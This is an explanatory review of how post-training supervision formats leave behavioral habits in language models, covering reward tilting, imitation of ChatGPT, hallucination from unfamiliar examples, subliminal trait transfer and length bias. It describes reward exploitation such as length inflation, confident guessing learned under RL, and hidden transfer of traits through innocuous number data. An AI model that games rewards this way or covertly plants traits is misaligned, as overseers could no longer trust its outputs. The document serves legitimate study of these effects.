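# Behavioral fingerprints of supervision formats: what demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rubrics, critiques and answer checks leave in language models

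## What is a supervision format, and how can it shape a model's habits?

Developers first train a large language model on a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This makes the model fluent, but it does not make it answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of Llama with further training, replies with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

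That further training is called post-training, and it needs a person or program to indicate which answers are good. A trainer can write a good answer, choose the better of two, rate a single answer, check it against a list of criteria, explain what is wrong with it, or compare the final result with a known solution. Each of these is a supervision format, the form in which the training signal reaches the model. Formats differ in cost and in the tasks they suit, and they may also differ in the habits they leave in models, such as long answers, flattery or confident guessing. A behavioral fingerprint is a habit that a format tends to leave beyond what the trainers wanted.

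### One medical question in six formats

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question that fits all six formats. A 50-year-old man weighs 65 kilograms and has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. His base deficit, a measure of the missing alkali, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer in the dataset multiplies the deficit by his weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is also risky. The examples below show what a trainer might record in each format. The demonstration and the rubric come from the dataset, and the others were invented to match.

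| Format | Record for the bicarbonate question |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The full reference answer, with the formula, the 780 mEq, the reasons for caution and the final 150 mEq |
| Pairwise preference | "A is better than B", where A recommends 150 mEq and B recommends 780 |
| Rating | "4 out of 5" for answer A |
| Rubric | Seven weighted criteria, among them the right formula, a dose of about 150 mEq and a reason for the partial dose |
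| Critique | "The arithmetic is right, but all 780 mEq at once risks overcorrection. Recommend a partial dose and explain why." |
| Verifiable reward | 1 if the final number is 150, otherwise 0 |

The demonstration gives a complete answer but doesn't mark which words matter, so the dose has the same status as the remark that "it is crucial to approach treatment with caution". A demonstration also can't show that a shorter answer would have been just as good, or what a bad answer looks like.

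A pairwise preference label holds a single bit, which records which answer the annotator preferred. The annotator has to work out why A is better in order to choose it, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, but the label omits the reason. In that paper's experiments, the rubrics that a language model wrote for the preference data averaged 2,062 characters, about 7.7 times the length of the annotators' own short rationales, which gives an idea of how much the label omits. If A is also longer or warmer than B, the label counts in favor of those traits as well as the safer dose. The label also doesn't rate either answer on an absolute scale. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some annotation tools ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer, on a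 scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced this to a binary label before training.

A rating can mark both answers as bad, which a comparison cannot. But ratings are reliable only if annotators agree on what a 4 means and each applies it consistently over time. Like a comparison, a rating doesn't explain why an answer is good or bad. The rater can also be a language model, called a judge. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained models on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10.

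A rubric brings the reasons back, at least those its writer foresaw. In the basic scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, the judge decides for each criterion $j$ whether answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a typical mistake 0.9. The bicarbonate rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one mistake to avoid, so its weights add up to 5.3. The one-sentence answer "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours" earns 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the mistake (recommending the full amount without mentioning the risks), which makes 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. A second answer works through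 the formula, lists all the patient's values, remarks that the acidosis is severe and needs careful treatment, and then recommends 780 mEq. A judge who credits it for the formula, the worked steps, the values and the remark would give it 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, so the answer with the wrong dose would score higher. With these weights, one wrong number can't lower the score enough to reflect how it ruins the whole answer. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, and they got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single overall mark.

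A critique describes both what is wrong with an answer and how to fix it, and it can identify a fault that nobody listed beforehand. But it doesn't include a score, and training methods mostly need either a text to imitate or a score to raise, so a critique usually has to be converted into another format before it can change a model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answer using written principles. Lambert describes the resulting training example as the prompt with the last revision, which makes it a demonstration that leaves out the critique. A single judgment can also combine formats. For example, a judge prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a comparison with a reference answer, a verdict, and a critique of the model's answer.

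The answer check is the narrowest of the six formats. A program extracts the final number and compares it with 150. The result doesn't depend on whether the answer warned of overcorrection, or whether the model worked out the dose or guessed it. An answer of 140 fails, although the reference only says "about" 150. Gunjal and colleagues observe that such a check is formally a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. This narrowness is often acceptable in mathematics and programming, where checks are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes. According to the survey, the case for rubrics is strongest in tasks that call for partial credit, good explanations or safety. Rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant formats where no check exists, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026).

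### From a judgment to a trained model

Demonstrations enter a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token after the prompt and the tokens so far. A lower loss means a higher probability for each next token of the demonstration. This is the loss of the original training on web text. The main difference, Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

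The other formats usually enter through a reward, one number for a whole answer. Ratings, rubric scores and answer checks are numbers already. Comparisons are not, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

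$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when both scores are equal, 62% when it leads by 0.5, and 88% when it leads by 2. To estimate the scores, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. The resulting reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen. Because only differences count, adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt, so they do not distinguish a prompt with two good answers from a prompt with two bad ones. Direct preference optimization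 (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims for the same optimum but trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its own answers earn more reward. Without restraint it would chase whatever the reward happens to overvalue. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it stood before this step:

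$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\eta$ is the optimization pressure. Higher pressure reduces the penalty for moving away.

One widely used algorithm for this step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues) and measures each answer's reward against the group's average and spread. It then makes answers above the average more probable and those below it less so. Because GRPO compares answers within the group, it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward.

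Best-of-N involves no training. It draws N answers from the model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N puts more optimization pressure on the answers. If developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, a procedure called rejection sampling, those answers serve as demonstrations selected by reward.

Papers in this literature use β in opposite ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses it for the pressure itself, so a larger β moves the model further. Lambert uses it for the weight of the penalty, $1/\eta$, as do Lamparth and colleagues, so a larger β holds the model back. The β of 0.02 in a GRPO run by Lamparth and colleagues is thus a pressure of 50. These values also aren't comparable across reward models, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the pressure. So two reward models that rank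 all answers identically can still produce different models.

### Copying and tilting

SFT and reward training treat habits differently. Averaged over the data, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the demonstrations. If 30% of the demonstrations for medical questions end with advice to see a doctor, an ideal SFT model will end 30% of its medical answers that way, and longer training on the same data would not raise that rate. Real models, with limited data and capacity, only approximate this.

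Reward training tilts the base policy instead. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers contain the advice, that they all score 0.5 higher than the others, and that rewards within each group are constant. At a pressure of 2, the answers with the advice gain a factor of $e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$ over the rest, and their new share is

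$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7} \approx 0.54$$

A reward gap of 0.5 is modest: in the Bradley-Terry model, it means annotators pick the answer with the advice 62% of the time. Yet the advice has gone from appearing in a minority of answers to appearing in a majority. At a pressure of 4, 76% of answers would contain it, and at 10, about 98% would.

Best-of-N can increase the share more sharply, since only the order of the rewards matters. If every answer with the advice scored even slightly higher than every answer without it, choosing the best of 4 would raise the share from 30% to $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, and choosing the best of 16 would raise it to more than 99%. In practice, the rewards of the two groups overlap, so the share usually rises more slowly.

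Shapira and colleagues proved the general rule behind these numbers. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any feature of an answer, for instance 1 if the advice is there and 0 if not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Since $Z(x)$ is positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward across the base policy's answers. In the example, with the lower reward set to zero, the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.72 - 1) \approx 0.36$. Dividing this by $Z \approx 1.52$ gives the increase of about 24 percentage points.

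The product $0.3 \times 0.7$ in that calculation is the share of answers with the feature times the share without it. It shrinks toward zero when the base policy nearly always or nearly never shows the feature. Under the same gap and pressure, a habit that starts in 1% of answers rises only to 2.7%, and in the ideal case a habit that starts at zero stays there. The same reward can therefore have a clear effect on one model and almost none on another.

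When the pressure is weak, the direction of the change depends only on the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. Strong pressure can reverse the direction. Suppose nine in ten answers with the feature score 0.5 below answers without it, and the tenth scores 2 above. On average, answers with the feature score 0.25 lower. At a pressure of 0.5, their share falls from 30% to 29%, as the average would suggest. At a pressure of 2, the few high-scoring answers outweigh the rest, and the share rises to 71%. Shapira and colleagues give a similar counterexample, which is a good reason not to predict a model's future habits from average rewards alone.

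*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that under ideal tilting with a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer that was three times as likely as another under the base policy remains three times as likely after training. The paper contrasts this with a method that conveys the same verdicts through demonstrations. The model is shown one of its own correct answers and trained toward the predictions it makes with that answer in view. This favors answers that resemble the sampled one, which is most often of the common kind. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two separate blocks of rewarded ones, GRPO kept probability on both blocks at every nonzero strength of the penalty. The demonstration method collapsed onto the block that the base policy slightly preferred, whatever the strength. Both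 methods used the same definition of a correct answer, but they differed in training algorithm as well as in the form of the signal.

The exact solution assumes conditions that real training often doesn't meet. Many training runs leave out the explicit KL penalty, though Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model because training starts from the base policy and rarely runs to the end. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself drives a model toward a few outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this and needs careful tuning. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, which no laboratory has, but in their experiments the sign of the reward gap did predict the direction of change.

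### Where a fingerprint can enter

A supervision format can leave a fingerprint through what it lets the judge see, what the judge rewards, and what optimization amplifies. The check on the bicarbonate dose covers only one number, so a model could drop every warning without losing reward. In a comparison, the judge sees two whole texts, including their length, tone and layout. An annotator may favor reassuring answers, and a judge model may mark a criterion as met because a response merely mentions a risk. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic tilt in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". They would class the same tilt in an answer check as a specification error, because a correct check should separate right answers from wrong ones. Optimization may then amplify even a slight tilt in the reward.

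Demonstrations shape a model's habits more directly than formats that rely on a judge. The model learns to imitate the writer, so it picks up the writer's habits at roughly the rate they occur in the demonstrations.

The format by itself determines only one of these factors, what the judge can see. The judge's tastes, the base policy and the pressure can all vary while the format stays the same, so it is easy to attribute a habit to the format when something else caused it. Habits are even harder to trace in released models, because most have been trained with several formats in turn. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million demonstrations, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with answer checks on some 10,000 prompts. A habit of the finished model could come from any of these stages.

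Better evidence comes from experiments that change the format but keep the model and prompts the same. Gunjal and colleagues ran roughly this comparison on medical prompts from HealthBench, a test that grades answers by physicians' rubrics. On held-out prompts, the model scored 20.4% after fine-tuning on expert answers, 23.9% after training on plain ratings, 31.7% after training on ratings made with a reference answer at hand, and 35.9% after training on rubrics written from reference answers. These differences are sizable, but they come from one set of prompts, and grading by rubric favors the model trained on rubrics. The training method also varied, with SFT used for the expert answers and GRPO for the other signals, and a total score doesn't show which habits produced it.

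## What do models copy from demonstrations?

In supervised fine-tuning, models learn some features of demonstrations much more easily than others. Suppose 600 of 1,000 demonstrations restate the question and then give a numbered list. All 600 push the model's parameters in roughly the same direction, whereas a town's founding date that appears in only one demonstration gets no reinforcement from the other 999. The list format also carries over to new prompts on subjects as different as taxes and bicycles, while the date helps only with questions about that town. And the base policy was already trained on many numbered lists from the web, so fine-tuning only has to make them more likely.

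If this is right, a model should pick up the layout, phrasing and tone of its demonstrations long before it picks up the knowledge in them. The first models trained to imitate ChatGPT were a test of this prediction.

### The ChatGPT copies of 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training similar models. They gathered about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

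In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged roughly 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 points to 15 after the training, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may be due to style, because the test requires a short, exact answer and the models had learned to converse. Still, the models showed no sign of having absorbed ChatGPT's knowledge, and adding more data didn't help.

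Their style, meanwhile, came close to matching ChatGPT's. The last column below compares two ChatGPT answers with each other, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
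| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its tone first, and 20 million tokens were enough for them to match it fully. In one example, the best imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning algorithms using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was wrong throughout. Crowd workers without expertise tended to miss such errors. The imitation models also learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does, so what looks like style can include behavior that developers want.

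These models are very weak by current standards, and their scores are of historical interest. In the same paper, however, Gudibande and colleagues also trained on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27. So demonstrations can improve factual answers when they concentrate on the task, although some of that gain probably came from learning to answer briefly.

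### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the initial training on web text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few demonstrations should be enough to teach that format. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote another 200 themselves in a deliberately uniform tone.

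On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations. LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request, yet it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

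This is good evidence that 1,000 demonstrations can produce a pleasant assistant, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the ChatGPT copies had also done well on human preference while getting their facts wrong. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 answers by hand and found that 44 met the request, but that doesn't separate style from knowledge either. Even if 1,000 examples teach only a format, a million might teach more.

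Later work has mostly criticized the hypothesis as vague. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods work to some degree, and never measured how much of the change is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its defenders rely on three different observations: that few examples suffice, that changing few parameters suffices, and that a good prompt suffices. Critics have exploited undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a description of something can be.

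### When a demonstration goes beyond what the model knows

Gudibande and colleagues warned, as several researchers had before them, that if a demonstration states a fact the model doesn't know, the model can't learn to recall it and may instead learn to produce something that looks like a fact.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a testable claim. When a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. The best such blind guess is

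$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. The guess is the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, it equals the mix of answers in the unfamiliar demonstrations. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar too.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions and Llama 2 7B. One training set spread the correct answers to unfamiliar questions evenly over A, B, C and D, and the other split them evenly between B and C. In the second set, guessing only B or C lowers the average loss on unfamiliar questions from $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors this guess. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set moved toward an even spread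 over the four letters, and those of the other model moved toward half B and half C. On familiar questions, both models favored the correct letter.

Kang and colleagues trained one model on the true answers to trivia questions. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". A third had just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model gave more and more wrong answers, while the second increasingly said it didn't know. The third hedged at about the same rate whether it knew the answer or not. Since the second and third models had the same number of "I don't know" labels, the difference came from which questions had them. A trainer who wants a model to hedge only on unfamiliar questions therefore has to find out what the base model knows. A demonstration that is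 harmless for one model may teach another to assert answers it doesn't know.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to fall back on confident guesses. With +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the damage over the course of training. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected its top answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts.

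The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. At the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. The harm came with longer training. Across all their runs, a straight line fitted the test accuracy (in percent) well:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

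Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two counts cover only the examples the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned the known half. This drops to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

When training stopped early, a model trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had originally known best. After 50 passes it answered only 55.8%, even though it had not been taught anything false about those questions. But training only on the facts the model already knew best gave lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts it had known only some of the time (43.6%).

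Gekhman and colleagues use wrong short answers as a proxy for hallucination and trained their models without demonstrations of declining to answer, so their experiments don't measure how a chatbot would behave in a long conversation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies mixed different kinds of knowledge in training, and it separates knowledge by type and task. It also reviews evidence that after a model learns new facts, the words of the new answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant, which may explain the hallucinations.

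### How recognizable is a model's writing?

If models copy style readily, a model's writing should show whose text it was trained on. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, first tested how distinctive each model's writing is. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to name the source. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

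They then altered the texts to find out which features distinguished the models. With the words in random order, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy, so word choice alone reveals much of the difference. With every word masked, leaving only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists, it reached 73.1%. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the answers and 58.1% after they were summarized. Some of the differences must therefore lie in what the models mention. Changing how words were sampled from a single model made almost no detectable difference.

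Even models that had gone through no post-training were fairly easy to tell apart, with 87.3% accuracy among four, so distinctive writing alone isn't evidence that a model learned its style from demonstrations. Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to a causal test. In the first, they fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, they fine-tuned copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on answers from either Llama or Gemma. A classifier told those copies apart 98.9% of the time.

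When the training method was held constant, the source of the demonstrations affected the writing far more than the base model did. The classifier score doesn't show which habits the models copied, and these models had no later reinforcement learning, which might have weakened or strengthened those habits. But a developer who reuses old answers as demonstrations can pass on the habits in them, and such reuse was one step in the spread of goblin mentions among OpenAI's models.

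### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these cases a reader could find the copied habit in the demonstrations. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that models can also copy traits that a reader could not find there, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by putting "You love owls" in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A "student" that started as the same model and trained only on these numbers came to prefer owls.

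Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect with 10,000 number sequences per trait and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, a Qwen2.5 7B student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, against 0.06% for a control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and nearly absent in Ministral. When the teacher loved elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student became slightly less likely to name that animal.

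Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this more concretely. The prompt that makes the teacher favor owls acts much like adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. That vector makes owls more likely and, as a side effect, slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers. A student that learns to reproduce those shifts ends up with a similar vector, and so with the preference for owls. In the paper's tests, removing the vector from the teacher eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and the vector's strength helped predict which animal preferences would transfer.

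A different model would represent owls differently, so the same numbers should not transfer the trait to it. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same with a skill. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated prompts, and students then trained on its answers. In the best setup, a student from the same base model improved from about 27% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, close to its control's 9.3%.

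Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguished between the different things "the same model" can mean. They used small Pythia models with identical architecture and training text, and counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
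|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is thus not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually small.

Researchers have also disputed whether the effect is an artifact of how the models were trained. Most of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose rank limits the changes it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but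 in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% it showed before training.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak to learning rates that hadn't been tuned for each rank. After tuning, the lowest ranks transferred the most: a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, against 3% with all weights trained. But other restraints on training, such as penalties on large changes, also increased transfer, as did more data. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia without an add-on. So "artifact" seems too strong a word, although full training on a modest dataset is usually safe.

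All these teachers were deliberately given strong biases. The experiments prove that the channel exists, but they don't measure how much of an ordinary habit, such as wordiness, passes through it. Traits can also pass through pairwise preferences. Feng and colleagues transferred them by selecting from an existing dataset the pairs that a biased teacher would favor.

### The format or the source?

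Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that critics of supervised fine-tuning blame the method for limits that come from the demonstrations. The loss makes the demonstrated answers more likely regardless of their source, which can be tired annotators, but also a stronger model, a long search or a filter that keeps only correct solutions. Imitation works well when the demonstrations cover the desired behavior densely, but it can't discover behavior they leave out. Li and Liu therefore consider any comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning ill-defined unless it specifies the source of the demonstrations.

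The experiments above largely support the position paper's argument. With the same loss, training on focused questions raised the scores that general conversation had lowered, and moving the "I don't know" labels changed a model from bluffing to hedging. Demonstrations still have some limits, because models copy even an excellent source's mannerisms along with its content.

Their argument also shows that the contrast between copying and tilting is less sharp than it looks. The ideal result of fine-tuning, $p_{\text{demo}}$, is what reward training would produce with the reward

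$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

Answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the base policy get a positive reward, and rarer ones a negative reward.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for single tokens. They showed that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's behavior. The fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. To extract it, they take the finished model's log-probability for the token and subtract the log-probability from a half-trained version. They subtract because log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up directly would favor short answers.

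Li and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem in which a worker earns 1.2 times the normal wage for overtime, and changed the 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens stayed the same. When they trained four models further on this reward, using the same 100,000 demonstrations, the models did better across four tests of instruction following than models trained with plain fine-tuning.

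Besides correct answers, the implicit reward also favors stock phrases that became more likely in the second half of training, and optimizing it could make them more common than they are in the demonstrations. Suppose that 30% of the base policy's answers and 60% of the demonstrations include advice to see a doctor. Ideal fine-tuning would raise the rate to 60%. If a developer takes the reward that corresponds to this change and doubles the optimization pressure, the tilting formula gives 84%. Li and colleagues compared overall quality and didn't track particular habits, so it is still unknown whether this happens in practice.

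## Why do pairwise preferences make answers longer and more polished?

A pairwise preference omits the annotator's reasons, so a reward model has to infer them from whatever the winning answers have in common, including length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer won in three datasets for training reward models. It won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, which contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack, where votes on the Stack Exchange websites decide the winner; and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model writes one reply under a good instruction and another under a bad one.

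These skews are slight. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55.7% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23. But Singhal and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.04, which makes the pressure 1/0.04, or 25. If every long answer scored 0.23 above every short one, the ideal policy at that pressure would multiply the odds of a long answer by $e^{25 \times 0.23}$, or about 300. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy, but even a small part of that shift would be easy to notice.

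### A reward for length alone

To see the skew's practical effect, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama 7B on each dataset. They then used these reward models to optimize fine-tuned models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
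| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the fine-tuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin separates length from other improvements. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, so there was less room to raise the reward by lengthening them.

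The last row of the table comes from a more drastic test. Singhal and colleagues discarded the learned reward and rewarded the model only for coming close to a target length $L$:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

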